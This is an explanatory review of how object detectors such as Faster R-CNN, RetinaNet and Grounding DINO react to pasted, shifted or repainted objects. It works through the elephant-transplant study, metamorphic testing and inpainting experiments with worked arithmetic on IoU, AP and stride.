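# How small changes in object position and background affect object detectors

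## What an object detector does, and what should happen when an object moves

An object detector is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that finds and names the objects in an image. For each object, it outputs a box around the object, a class name such as "dog" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance systems rely on detectors. An image classifier has a simpler job, which is to give the whole image one label without locating anything in it. Since 2018, researchers have found that a detector's output can change when someone pastes an object into the image, shifts the image by a pixel or replaces the background. In the best-known case, the pasted object was an elephant in a living room. To judge these findings, readers need to know how a detector gets from pixels to boxes, how researchers score the boxes, and how a good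 detector should respond when something in the image moves.

Many of the experiments use COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of photographs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 pictures of everyday scenes and had crowd workers trace the outlines of about 2.5 million objects. They picked 91 classes that a four-year-old would recognise and released outlines for 80 of them, so a standard COCO detector has 80 possible class names. A web search for "dog" tends to return large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" to get messier pictures. COCO images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average, against 3.0 in ImageNet, the usual collection for classifiers, and 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, an older detection set. The outlines make it easy to cut an object out and paste it elsewhere. Lin, Maire and colleagues point out that many COCO objects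 are so small or ambiguous that they can be identified only from context. A detector trained on such pictures can therefore do better by using an object's surroundings.

### One image through a detector

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, a detector that makes a convenient example because it has few steps. Suppose its input is a photograph 768 pixels square.

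The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters, often three positions wide and three high, across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its own weights and adds up the results. These sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Part of a filter would extend past the edge of the input at the border, so designers surround the input with extra values, usually zeros, called padding.

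Many layers also skip positions to save computation. A layer with a stride of 2 computes an output at every second position, so its map is half as wide as its input. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) gives the output width as (W − k + 2p)/s + 1, where W is the input width, k the filter width, p the padding on each side and s the stride. For W = 768, k = 3, p = 1 and s = 2, the output width is 384 after rounding down. Strides multiply from layer to layer. RetinaNet produces five maps, the finest at 1/8 of the image's width and the coarsest at 1/128, so for a 768 × 768 image they range from 96 × 96 positions down to 6 × 6. One step on the coarsest map corresponds to 128 pixels in the image.

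As the maps shrink, each position depends on a larger patch of the image, called its receptive field. In Faster R-CNN, an earlier detector, the receptive field is 171 or 228 pixels, depending on the backbone, for images scaled to 600 pixels on the shorter side (Ren, He and colleagues, *Faster R-CNN*, 2015). A position centred on a coffee cup therefore also depends on the table and whatever is next to the cup.

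RetinaNet then places nine candidate boxes, called anchors, at every position of every map, in three sizes and three shapes. For the 768-pixel image that makes 110,484 anchors, close to the roughly 100,000 that Lin, Goyal and colleagues give. One small network scores each anchor for each class, and another computes four numbers that move and stretch the anchor to fit a nearby object. Almost all the anchors cover background. RetinaNet drops everything that scores below 0.05 and keeps at most 1,000 boxes per map.

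The remaining boxes include many duplicates, since a dozen anchors around one dog will produce nearly the same box. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount (0.5 in RetinaNet), and repeats with the next-highest remaining box. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS keeps both boxes if their overlap is 0.49 but deletes the lower-scoring one if it is 0.51, even if the boxes belong to two different dogs standing close together.

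Users of a detector usually apply a second, stricter cut-off. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, set it at 0.4 for their example pictures. At that setting, the detection of a dog disappears if its score falls from 0.41 to 0.39, even though the network's computation has barely changed. Before-and-after pictures in which a detection disappears may therefore reflect only a small change in score.

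### Four families of detector

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first network scores about 20,000 anchors in a typical image only as object or background, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) cuts the resulting proposals to about 2,000. The second network classifies the best of these and refines their boxes.

One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and the YOLO series, predict classes and boxes directly from the feature map. The YOLO series began with *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015). The original YOLO divided a 448-pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid and made the cell containing an object's centre responsible for detecting it. Each cell was 64 pixels wide, but if an object's centre was near a cell border, a shift of only a pixel or so could move it into the next cell. Each prediction also used features from the entire image. Redmon and colleagues considered this a strength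 because YOLO mistook background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, a two-stage detector.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presents DETR, which feeds the output of a convolutional backbone into a transformer, a network in which every position can exchange information with every other. The backbone's feature map is 1/32 of the image's width. DETR has a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, and each yields either one box or the answer "no object". Training matches each real object to exactly one query, which discourages duplicates, so DETR needs neither anchors nor NMS. A transformer does not by itself represent position, so DETR adds a position code to the input of its attention layers.

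Open-vocabulary detectors have no fixed list of classes. Grounding DINO (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), for example, takes an image and a text and returns boxes matched to phrases in the text.

The families have begun to share techniques. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, note that most convolutional detectors still depend on NMS. Their model doesn't use it by default, but has an optional output branch that does and is slightly more accurate.

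### Overlap and average precision

A detector's box almost never matches the true box to the pixel, so researchers judge whether it is close enough by measuring overlap, also called intersection over union or IoU, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the overlap is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67. The usual minimum for a correct box is 0.5, which this prediction would still meet if it were off by 33 pixels. The allowed error is smaller for small objects. If both boxes are 10 × 10 pixels, a prediction that is off by 4 pixels has an overlap of 60/140, or about 0.43, and counts as wrong.

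The same arithmetic helps explain experiments with one-pixel shifts. If the image moved by one pixel and a detector's 100-pixel box stayed where it was, the overlap would still be 0.98. So when a one-pixel shift turns a correct detection of an ordinary-sized object into an error, the cause is almost always that the class name or score changed, or that the box moved much further than the image did, rather than that the box lagged one pixel behind.

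The standard score for a whole detector is average precision (AP). For one class, the evaluation program sorts the detections from all images by confidence and goes down the list, marking each as correct or wrong. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP averages the precision over all levels of recall. Suppose the test images contain three dogs and the ranked detections are correct, correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 1 when the first dog is found, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so AP is the average of these, about 0.92. If the detector misses the third dog, the precision for that dog counts as 0 and AP falls to 0.67.

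AP50 is this figure averaged over the classes, counting a box as correct only if its overlap is at least 0.5. Plain "AP" on COCO is stricter, because it is the mean of the same calculation at ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. One version of RetinaNet had an AP50 of 59.1 but an AP of 39.1, on a scale of 0 to 100. In 2026 the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 AP, depending on size, and the largest model in *GTR* (2026), another family of real-time detectors, reaches 59.4. Grounding DINO reached 52.5 without any COCO training images. These comparisons are rough, because Lin, Goyal and colleagues tested RetinaNet on COCO's test images, while the newer papers used its validation images. AP figures are properly comparable only on identical images and settings, as *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) notes.

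AP is also a poor measure of instability because it pools results across all the images. COCO's usual validation set has 5,000 images. If a small change to all of them makes the detector miss a hundred objects it had found and find a hundred it had missed, AP may hardly change. Measuring how often the output changes requires comparing the detections image by image or devising a score for the purpose.

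### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, f for a model and T for a change such as "move everything ten pixels to the right". The model is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x),

that is, if the output stays the same. It is equivariant to T if

f(Tx) = T f(x),

which means that the output changes in the same way as the input. A classifier should be invariant to shifts, since a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog ten pixels over. A detector should be equivariant: its boxes should move ten pixels along with the dog. Manfredi and Wang describe the ideal detector in these terms, as one that outputs the same predictions, only shifted. The class names and scores should stay as they were.

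Both the design and the training of convolutional networks gave good reason to expect them to behave this way. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) traces the expectation to Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the 1980s inspired today's convolutional networks. Fukushima argued that because every layer was convolutional, the position of a pattern would not affect the final response. His experiments supported this for written characters, including characters that were not in the training set. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so if the image shifts, the map shifts with it. This property is called equivariance. A classifier that then sums the last map over all positions gets the same total wherever the pattern lies, which is called invariance. Developers also routinely train on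 randomly cropped or shifted copies of each image. Redmon and colleagues, for instance, used random shifts of up to 20 per cent of the image size.

Stride spoils the first argument. Mouton and colleagues show how with a row of ten numbers and the filter [1, 0, 1]:

| Input | Output at every position | Output with stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| the same, moved one place right | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 |
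| the same, moved two places right | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0 0 1 1 |

Without stride, the output moves with the input. With a stride of 2, moving the input one place turns the ones in the output into twos, because the filter lands on different numbers. Signal engineers would attribute this to aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling too coarsely. Moving the input two places brings the ones back, one place further along. So equivariance holds only for shifts that are a multiple of the stride.

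Ren and colleagues write that if an object moves, its proposal should move too, and that their method guarantees this. In a footnote, they add that the guarantee holds only up to the network's total stride, which was 16 pixels. It therefore covers a shift of 16 pixels, apart from effects at the image border, but not a shift of one pixel. Only experiments can show how badly a trained detector behaves after a one-pixel shift.

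### Three kinds of change

The experiments make three changes to an image. One is a whole-image shift, in which every pixel moves by the same small amount, roughly as if the camera had turned slightly. The objects keep their places relative to one another, so the content of the scene can't explain a changed name or score, which makes this the cleanest test of equivariance.

In object displacement, one object moves and the rest of the scene stays put. The object's box should move with it, and all the other boxes should stay where they are, as long as the object does not cover anything. Experimenters usually do this by object transplanting, which means cutting the object out along its outline and pasting it elsewhere in the same image or into another. This gives the object new neighbours and a new position relative to the stride, hides some of the scene, and may leave an unnatural edge. If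 the output changes, any of these could be the cause.

Background substitution keeps the object's own pixels and replaces everything around them. Ideally, the detector's output for that object should not change, though this is more debatable than for a shift. If a grey blob is recognisable as a computer mouse only because it lies beside a keyboard, it is arguably reasonable for a detector to stop reporting a mouse once the keyboard is gone. This argument does not apply to a large, sharp, unobstructed dog, which is recognisable without its surroundings.

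A detector can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a result from one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a network with no stride would be perfectly equivariant under whole-image shifts, apart from border effects, but it could still recognise boats entirely by the water around them and miss every boat on a trailer. New backgrounds would hardly affect a network that used only the pixels inside each box, but a one-pixel shift might, because of its stride.

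None of the three is an adversarial attack. An adversarial example is an image with noise added to make a particular model fail, typically found by searching through a huge number of possible changes. Finding one shows that the model can fail, but is little evidence of how often it will fail in ordinary use. Azulay and Weiss stress that their perturbation is fixed in advance and the same for every image, so the share of images on which the output changes is a true failure rate. The distinction is not absolute, because some studies search for failures on a small scale. Some report the worst result over a small set of shifts, and Manfredi and Wang pick the most damaging of four versions of each image, though these versions are only four positions of an otherwise unaltered photograph.

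## The transplant experiments of Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another of a living room, and ran an object detector on the result. They then moved the elephant to a series of other positions, running the detector each time. They used Faster R-CNN with a NASNet backbone, which was designed by automated search, and considered the detector one of the strongest available.

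The living room contains a man on the edge of a chair, playing a video game. Without the elephant, the detector correctly found the man, the chair, a couch, a television and some books, according to *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Quanta Magazine's September 2018 article on the study. With the elephant added, the detector missed it altogether at some positions, and where it did find the elephant, the confidence score could change sharply. At one position it labeled the elephant a "chair", and Quanta Magazine also mentions a "sheep". The elephant also affected the detection of objects that it did not touch. Depending on the elephant's position, the detector missed a cup or the books, or labeled the chair a couch.

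The most surprising result is that pasting an elephant into a room can change the detection of a cup on the other side, even though the cup's pixels are the same as before. It is less surprising that a detector would struggle with the elephant itself, which is out of place, or with a cup hidden behind it.

### Making and choosing the pictures

Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledged that the elephant scene might seem contrived, so they generated more examples by picking two photographs at random from COCO's 2017 validation images and transplanting a random labelled object from one into the other. They skipped objects too large to move much within the frame and objects so small that only their context identified them. They moved each object across the photograph in steps of 10 pixels, keeping it fully inside the frame. In a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, an object 200 pixels square has 45 ×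 29 = 1,305 possible positions, which is consistent with the roughly one thousand test images they report for a typical pair.

The method copies pixels without resizing them, so an elephant that stood far from the camera may end up the size of a chair. At many positions, the transplanted object hangs in mid-air.

The researchers tested five detectors, all trained on COCO: two versions of Faster R-CNN, two of Mask R-CNN (an extension of Faster R-CNN that also traces objects' outlines), and SSD, a light one-stage detector. Their average precision (AP) ranged from 21 for SSD to 43 for the Faster R-CNN with NASNet, which took 1.83 seconds per image on a Titan X graphics card.

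In a photograph of hot dogs on a table, the NASNet detector found both the hot dogs and the table. When the researchers added a keyboard, the detector found it with high confidence, but it detected a hot dog partly covered by the keyboard twice, as a sandwich and as a doughnut, and labelled the visible part of a small sign a book. With the keyboard elsewhere, it labelled the area below the table a couch and the partly covered sign-holder a chair. With the keyboard in another position, it labelled the left hot dog a teddy bear. When the researchers transplanted a bear into a different photograph, the same detector reported a kite, a knife and a mobile phone, each with the bear in a different position.

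The object pairs are random, but the published pictures are not a random sample of positions. Rosenfeld and colleagues ranked the results by the number of class names at each position that the detector had not reported for the original photograph, so the pictures favour positions where many new names appeared. The pictures also show only detections with a score above 0.5, so some of the "new" objects may merely have crossed that cut-off. The pictures are convincing evidence that these errors exist, but they don't show how common the errors are.

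### Copies within the same photograph

A detector that has never seen an elephant beside a bookshelf might reasonably be less sure of both, but Rosenfeld and colleagues replied that nobody can expect a training set to contain every pair of classes. COCO's 80 classes make 3,160 pairs, and in *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that some of them, such as toaster and giraffe, never appear together in its training photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues added that people recognise objects in the wrong setting, although it takes them longer. Newer models still have trouble with unusual combinations. Gairola and colleagues found that they score 5 to 11 percentage points lower when an object appears with atypical neighbours.

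To address the objection directly, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to another place in the same photograph. The copy adds no new class of object to the photograph, and it comes from the same camera in the same light. The errors persisted in the four randomly picked photographs they show. The detector labelled a cow's foot a "remote" when it was near a television. It labelled the bottom of a plant a handbag or a cup when the plant was partly covered and a person's hand was nearby.

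These copies answer the complaint about absurd pairs well, since the errors occur without one. The detector may still be guessing from context, however. People keep remote controls near televisions and hold cups and handbags in their hands, so both errors look like what a network would produce if it used the surroundings to identify an unclear shape. The copies also keep most of the other unnatural effects of pasting, such as hard edges and half-covered objects, and Rosenfeld and colleagues give no error rate for them.

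### How often the other detections changed

The only measured rates in the study come from 29 images. For these, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved the transplanted object in steps of 5 pixels and compared the detections at each position with those in the original photograph. They paired each original box with at most one new box of the same class, choosing the pairs so that the total overlap was as large as possible. The score for a position is

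S = (sum of the overlaps of the matched pairs) / max(|D_xy| − 1, |D_0|),

where |D_0| is the number of detections in the original photograph and |D_xy| is the number with the object at position (x, y). The −1 allows for the detection of the transplanted object itself. If every original box comes back in exactly the same place and nothing else appears, S is 1.

Suppose the detector finds four objects in the original photograph. After someone adds an elephant, it finds the elephant and three of the four objects, at overlaps of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85, but loses the fourth. Then |D_xy| − 1 is 3 and |D_0| is 4, so S = 2.70/4 = 0.675. Rosenfeld and colleagues count a position as "affected" if S is below a chosen threshold. This position is affected at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5. (The caption of their table describes the threshold as the smallest overlap at which two boxes match, but the text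 applies it to S.)

The table gives the average percentage of affected positions:

| Positions and matching rule | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All positions, ignoring class names | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Object covers at most 20% of any original box | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Object covers no original box | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

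The largest figure, 75.6 per cent, is the least informative, because S can fall below 0.99 when boxes move by a single pixel, a change that no user of a detector would notice.

The 20.6 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 reflects much larger changes. If the remaining boxes hardly move, S falls below 0.5 only when the detector loses or relabels about half of the objects, adds about as many false ones as it had originally found, or does some of both. But 20.6 per cent is not an error rate, because some of these changes are correct. When the elephant completely hides the cup, a good detector should stop reporting the cup, which lowers S. When the elephant hides half of the chair, a box that shrinks to the visible half is arguably right too.

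Misclassification accounts for a fairly small part of the failures. If boxes may match regardless of class, the share of affected positions falls only to 15.9 per cent, so in about three-quarters of those positions the detector lost, moved or added boxes badly enough to fail even when class is ignored.

The bottom row includes only positions where the transplanted object's box overlaps none of the original boxes, which avoids the problem of hidden objects. Of these positions, 4.5 per cent are affected at a threshold of 0.5, and 22.4 per cent at 0.99. Positions without overlap can therefore contribute at most 4.5 of the 20.6 percentage points in the top row at a threshold of 0.5. At least three-quarters of the affected positions at that threshold are ones where the transplanted object's box overlaps an original box.

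For scenes with fewer than 20 detections, the figure of 9 per cent in the same row is also an upper limit on how often an object that covered nothing made another object disappear or change its name. Losing or renaming a single detection in such a scene brings S below 0.95, since even 18 perfect matches out of 19 give only 0.947. The true rate may be lower, because small movements of the boxes can also push S below 0.95. The long-range effect in the living room is real, but in these images it occurred at fewer than one in ten positions.

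These figures don't measure whether the detector found the transplanted object. Suppose it misses the elephant but reports a dog that isn't there. The formula subtracts 1 for the dog, so S is the same as if the detector had found the elephant. If it reports the elephant twice, once as an elephant and once as a sheep, S falls even though nothing has happened to the other objects. The study claims that a transplanted object goes undetected or changes label as it moves, but it gives only examples, not a rate. The claims are plausible, though. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), which used an image generator to paint objects into street scenes, Grounding DINO's misses depended more on where an object was than on what it was.

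The sample is also small. Each photograph yields thousands of positions at 5-pixel steps, but neighbouring positions give almost the same picture, so the evidence is closer to 29 observations than to tens of thousands. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not say which detector they used for the table or what confidence cut-off they applied, and they give no measure of how much the 29 images differed. A few crowded or difficult photographs could have produced much of the total. All the detectors date from 2018 or earlier, but in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) report a related weakness in current vision-language models, which often change their answers to questions about images after shifts of a few pixels.

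Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos also found a long-range effect outside object detection. They uploaded a couple of their images to the website of Google's Vision API, a commercial image-recognition service. One image showed a keyboard well away from a sign. The service read the sign as "dog bi" with the keyboard in one place and as "La Cop" with it in another. The researchers called this a preliminary experiment, and it is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the problem was not limited to the five detectors they had downloaded.

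### A cat labelled as a zebra

Rosenfeld and colleagues list several possible causes, including partly hidden objects, unnatural edges, guesses from context, and knock-on effects in non-maximum suppression (NMS). They favour feature interference, which they describe as perhaps the root cause of most of what they saw.

To classify an object, Faster R-CNN takes the features inside a rectangle around it and keeps the strongest values from each part of the rectangle. Few objects are rectangular, so the rectangle also contains background and parts of neighbouring objects. Each feature's receptive field can also extend far beyond the rectangle. The features used to classify a cat therefore mix information about the cat with information about the sofa, the rug and an elephant, if one is close enough. This mixture often helps with small or partly hidden objects, but the surroundings affect the features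 even when they don't help.

The researchers tested this on a partly visible cat that YOLOv3, a fast one-stage detector, had labelled as a zebra. They altered the pixels around the cat step by step:

| Pixels outside the box | Pixels inside the box that are not cat | Label |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | zebra |
| set to zero | unchanged | zebra |
| set to zero | set to zero | cat |
| random values | set to zero | dog |

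The cat's pixels were the same every time, so the change from "zebra" to "cat" is good evidence that the other pixels inside the box caused the original mistake.

The evidence that pixels outside the box contribute to the failures is weaker. Removing the real surroundings didn't change the "zebra" label, so the pixels inside the box were enough to produce it. The label changed to "dog" only when the box was framed with random noise, which ordinary photographs don't contain. This proves that distant pixels can affect the label, but not that a real sofa or bookshelf would, and the test used only one cat. If feature interference explains most of the failures, as the researchers believe, the effect inside the box is probably the larger part. That would fit the table, where most of the damage involves overlap.

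Unnatural edges are a serious rival explanation. Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that pasting an object along its outline creates abrupt edges that may not have appeared in a detector's training data. There is good evidence that networks respond to such edges. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained Faster R-CNN to find particular grocery products, using pictures made by pasting the products onto photographs of rooms. When the products were pasted without blending, the detector reached an AP50 of 65.9 on real kitchens. When the researchers included each scene several times, with the edges blended in different ways, it reached 73.7. They argue that training on hard edges teaches a network to detect the edges and neglect the product. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) confirms that plain pasting gives the worst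 results of the methods compared.

Both of these studies concern detectors trained on pasted pictures. The detectors in the elephant study were trained on ordinary photographs and were shown pasted edges only in the test, so they might react differently. Comparing hard and blended edges at the same positions would test this directly, but Rosenfeld and colleagues report no such comparison. *MObI* (2025) used an image generator to repaint objects in driving scenes, and the boxes of the untouched objects stayed "almost identical". However, the repainted objects also stayed in their natural places, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the edges either.

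When the copied object comes from the same image, the pairs of objects are ordinary, so hard edges are probably the best alternative explanation to feature interference. Both explanations can be true, because a hard edge inside the cup's box, or within its receptive fields, is another foreign feature mixed with the cup's own.

### Tsotsos's proposal of a second pass

Rosenfeld and colleagues draw their suggested remedy from earlier work on human vision. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (Tsotsos, 2017) describes vision as a pyramid of layers, each with fewer positions than the one below, much like the backbone of a detector. Every point in the image influences a widening cone of units above it. If two objects are near each other, their cones intersect, and the units in the intersection respond to both. Tsotsos calls this crosstalk. The receptive fields of units near the top also include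 an object's surroundings along with the object, a related difficulty that he calls the context problem.

His model of attention, Selective Tuning, deals with this by processing the image more than once. Signals first travel up through the layers, and the strongest response at the top identifies a candidate object. A signal then travels back down from that response, tracing which units contributed to it and suppressing the units around them. On the next upward pass, the network processes the same image with much less interference from the neighbours. The cycle repeats if the task requires it, though each pass through the layers adds to the delay.

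Tsotsos gave Quanta Magazine a simpler explanation. A standard detector sends information in one direction, so by the last layer every feature in every location may interfere with every output. People, however, can take a second look. Someone who glimpses a circle and a square, one red and one blue, may mix up the colours but will often notice the mistake and look again, attending only to the square.

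Some evidence supports this as an account of human vision. *Feed-forward visual processing suffices for coarse localization*, a study from 2019, found that people can locate an object roughly with one forward pass but need feedback to locate it precisely among distractions. Rosenfeld and colleagues left for future work whether a second pass would steady an object detector. A second pass should help most in cases like the cat, where enough of the object is visible and other pixels in its box cause the trouble. It can do little for a cup that is almost entirely behind an elephant, because suppression cannot recover the missing pixels.

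### Reception

The elephant made the study unusually easy to explain, and the work soon reached readers outside computer vision. In Quanta Magazine, the neuroscientist Gary Marcus of New York University, who was not involved, called the study a clever and important reminder that "'deep learning' isn't really that deep". Rosenfeld told the magazine that the results showed how brittle current detectors were. The article did not include any of the measured rates.

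The paper includes a warning about self-driving cars: a car cannot drive safely if it might fail to detect a pedestrian because it passed a turkey a second earlier. The experiment does not support this warning, because its detectors process each image separately, so a turkey that has left the frame cannot affect detection in the next image. A turkey still in view could affect detection, but judging by the table, it would do so much less often if it wasn't in front of the pedestrian.

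In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision*, a 2019 article in The Gradient, Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu cite the elephant used by Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos as an example of networks being too sensitive to context. They also describe an experiment in which someone edited a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle. The network labelled the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird, presumably because humans are more likely than monkeys to carry guitars, and birds are more likely than guitars to be in a jungle. Yuille and Liu blame the training data, which shows each object in only a limited number of settings. They doubt that a dataset could ever be large enough to fix this, because the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of objects. They recommend models that build up objects and scenes from reusable parts.

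Feature interference would mean that the network itself causes the errors. If the training data are the main cause, training on more varied arrangements should at least reduce the errors, even if it never removes them. More pictures may help much less if the network cannot separate an object from its surroundings. The transplant experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because all the detectors were trained on COCO. Someone would have to train the same network on different datasets and then move the same elephant through the same living room image.

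## Later tests that insert or move one object

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos did not measure how often their detectors missed the transplanted object, or separate the effect of the object from that of its hard, pasted edge. Later researchers have worked on both problems, though rarely in the same experiment, and have tested newer detectors. The first were software testers who wanted to find a detector's errors automatically.

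### Metamorphic testing

Testers usually check a program by comparing its output with a known right answer. For an object detector, someone would have to label every test image by hand. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing the program's outputs for an input and an altered version of it. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a calculator gives the same sine for 1.3 and π − 1.3. A rule that should hold between the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

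Wang and Su (2020), in *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems*, applied the idea to detectors. Their relation is that adding an object should leave the other detections as they were. Write D(x) for the detections in an image x, and x + o for the same image with an object o inserted. The relation is then

D(x + o) without the detections of o = D(x).

The MetaOD system extracts objects from photographs, selects one, and inserts it into a background image in a way meant to look natural. It then runs the detector on the background image with and without the object and reports an error if the relation does not hold. The score in the elephant study uses almost the same comparison, but it measures how closely the two results agree.

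Wang and Su tested four commercial detection services and four pretrained models from TensorFlow's library, and found tens of thousands of errors. This was much better evidence that commercial systems also had the problem than the earlier anecdote about Google's website. The total doesn't show how common the errors are, because it grows with the number of images that MetaOD generates. Wang and Su also retrained a model on the images that had caused errors, which raised its average precision (AP) from 9.3 to 10.5. The retrained model was still weak compared with even SSD, the weakest detector in the elephant study, which had an AP of 21 on COCO. The gain is therefore poor evidence that such retraining would help a strong detector.

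A violation of MetaOD's relation shows that two outputs disagree, but not which one is wrong. If a detector misses a cup in the original photograph but finds it after someone inserts a dog, the change counts as an error even though the second output is better. The relation also doesn't test whether the detector finds the dog.

Later systems added the requirement that the inserted object be detected. *MultiTest* (2024), for systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner, uses the relation D(x + o) = D(x) ∪ {o}, meaning that the detections after inserting object o should be the original detections plus o. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), for vehicles that share their sensor data, adds a relation for deletion, under which the system should stop reporting the deleted object and keep its other correct detections unchanged. According to both papers, requiring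 exact equality would cause many false alarms because boxes drift slightly. The strictest threshold in the elephant study had the same problem.

*ObjTest* inserts, removes or replaces objects, and its developers ran it on three sizes of YOLOv5. In *Object Removal for Testing Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) removed objects from driving scenes. Removal can't put an object in an unlikely setting, since everything that remains was already there, but the tester has to fill in the pixels behind the missing object.

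### Objects painted into street scenes

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues measured how often a detector misses the inserted object, which the elephant study had not done. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can repaint part of a photograph to fit its surroundings (inpainting).

They started with 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a collection of street scenes with small obstacles on the road. Each photograph had one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. They used an image generator to repaint an oval area where the object was, prompting it with up to four random dictionary words followed by "hybrid", which produced some very strange objects. They made 20 versions of each photograph, or 3,580 images in total, and discarded failures by hand, leaving 3,539 for the test. They tested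 four open-vocabulary detectors (Grounding DINO, YOLO-World, MDETR and OmDet-Turbo) and a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO.

The researchers gave the open-vocabulary detectors five different texts, all of them vague. The table gives the percentage of objects that two of the detectors missed, calculated from the published counts:

| Text | Grounding DINO, real objects | Grounding DINO, inpainted | YOLO-World, real objects | YOLO-World, inpainted |
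|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 14.0 | 16.4 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| "object . animal . person" | 6.7 | 15.6 | 53.1 | 71.7 |
| "object on the street" | 9.5 | 26.4 | 25.7 | 49.4 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 34.1 | 38.3 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| "something on the street" | 44.1 | 54.3 | 77.7 | 90.8 |

Changing "object" to "obstacle" in the third text raised YOLO-World's miss rate on the inpainted objects from 49.4 to 98.8 per cent, although the images were the same. Comparing these detectors with older ones therefore requires fixing the wording first. Grounding DINO had a low miss rate with "object . animal . person", but it also made almost 49,000 detections that matched no labelled object, about 14 per image. Many of these may be real things that nobody had labelled.

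The inpainted objects seem harder to detect than the real ones, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. The scoring used the original object's box as the correct one, and the generator did not always fill that box. When Mütze and colleagues lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.1, Grounding DINO's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure much like AP, rose from 0.34 to 0.55 on the inpainted objects with the text "object on the street". On the real objects it rose only from 0.36 to 0.38. So the detector had found many of the inpainted objects counted as missed, but its boxes overlapped the original boxes too little.

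Misses recurred in some scenes almost regardless of what the generator had painted into them. The researchers made four versions of the dataset with different generator settings and counted the misses in each scene. These counts had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 between versions, although the objects differed, and a lower correlation of 0.44 to 0.61 with misses of the real objects. But each scene always had its object in the same place, so either the scene or the object's position could have been responsible.

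To separate these, the researchers selected a few scenes and made 2,000 copies of each, with a random object at a random point on the road. The repainted area was always 100 × 130 pixels, so size in the image could not explain the results. They drew heatmaps showing the share of objects detected at each point. Grounding DINO's misses formed clusters. In one scene where it had detected most objects at the original place, it detected objects poorly in the lower right corner and also did worse towards the upper left. In scenes where it had missed most objects at the original place, it detected them reliably in other parts of the road. The clusters also appeared in a scene from another dataset, NuImages, where the generator was prompted to paint a robot every time.

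Mütze and colleagues conclude that an object's location matters more than what it is. The robot images support this well, since the kind of object was constant. However, the blind spots moved from scene to scene and differed between detectors and texts, so "location" here means a place in a particular scene, with its own road surface, light and neighbours, not a fixed part of the frame. The heatmaps also come from a few selected scenes, and the researchers do not calculate how much of the variation is due to location and how much to the kind of object. Some apparent blind spots may also be places where the generator more often failed to paint the object.

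### Moving an object within its own photograph

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested displacement by moving objects within their own scenes instead of inserting foreign ones. They began with the 4,952 photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set that contain a labelled object. In each test image, they moved one object by 5, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the image's size or, in separate tests, rotated, shrank or enlarged it. They filled the area the object had left using LaMa, an inpainting network built for removing objects.

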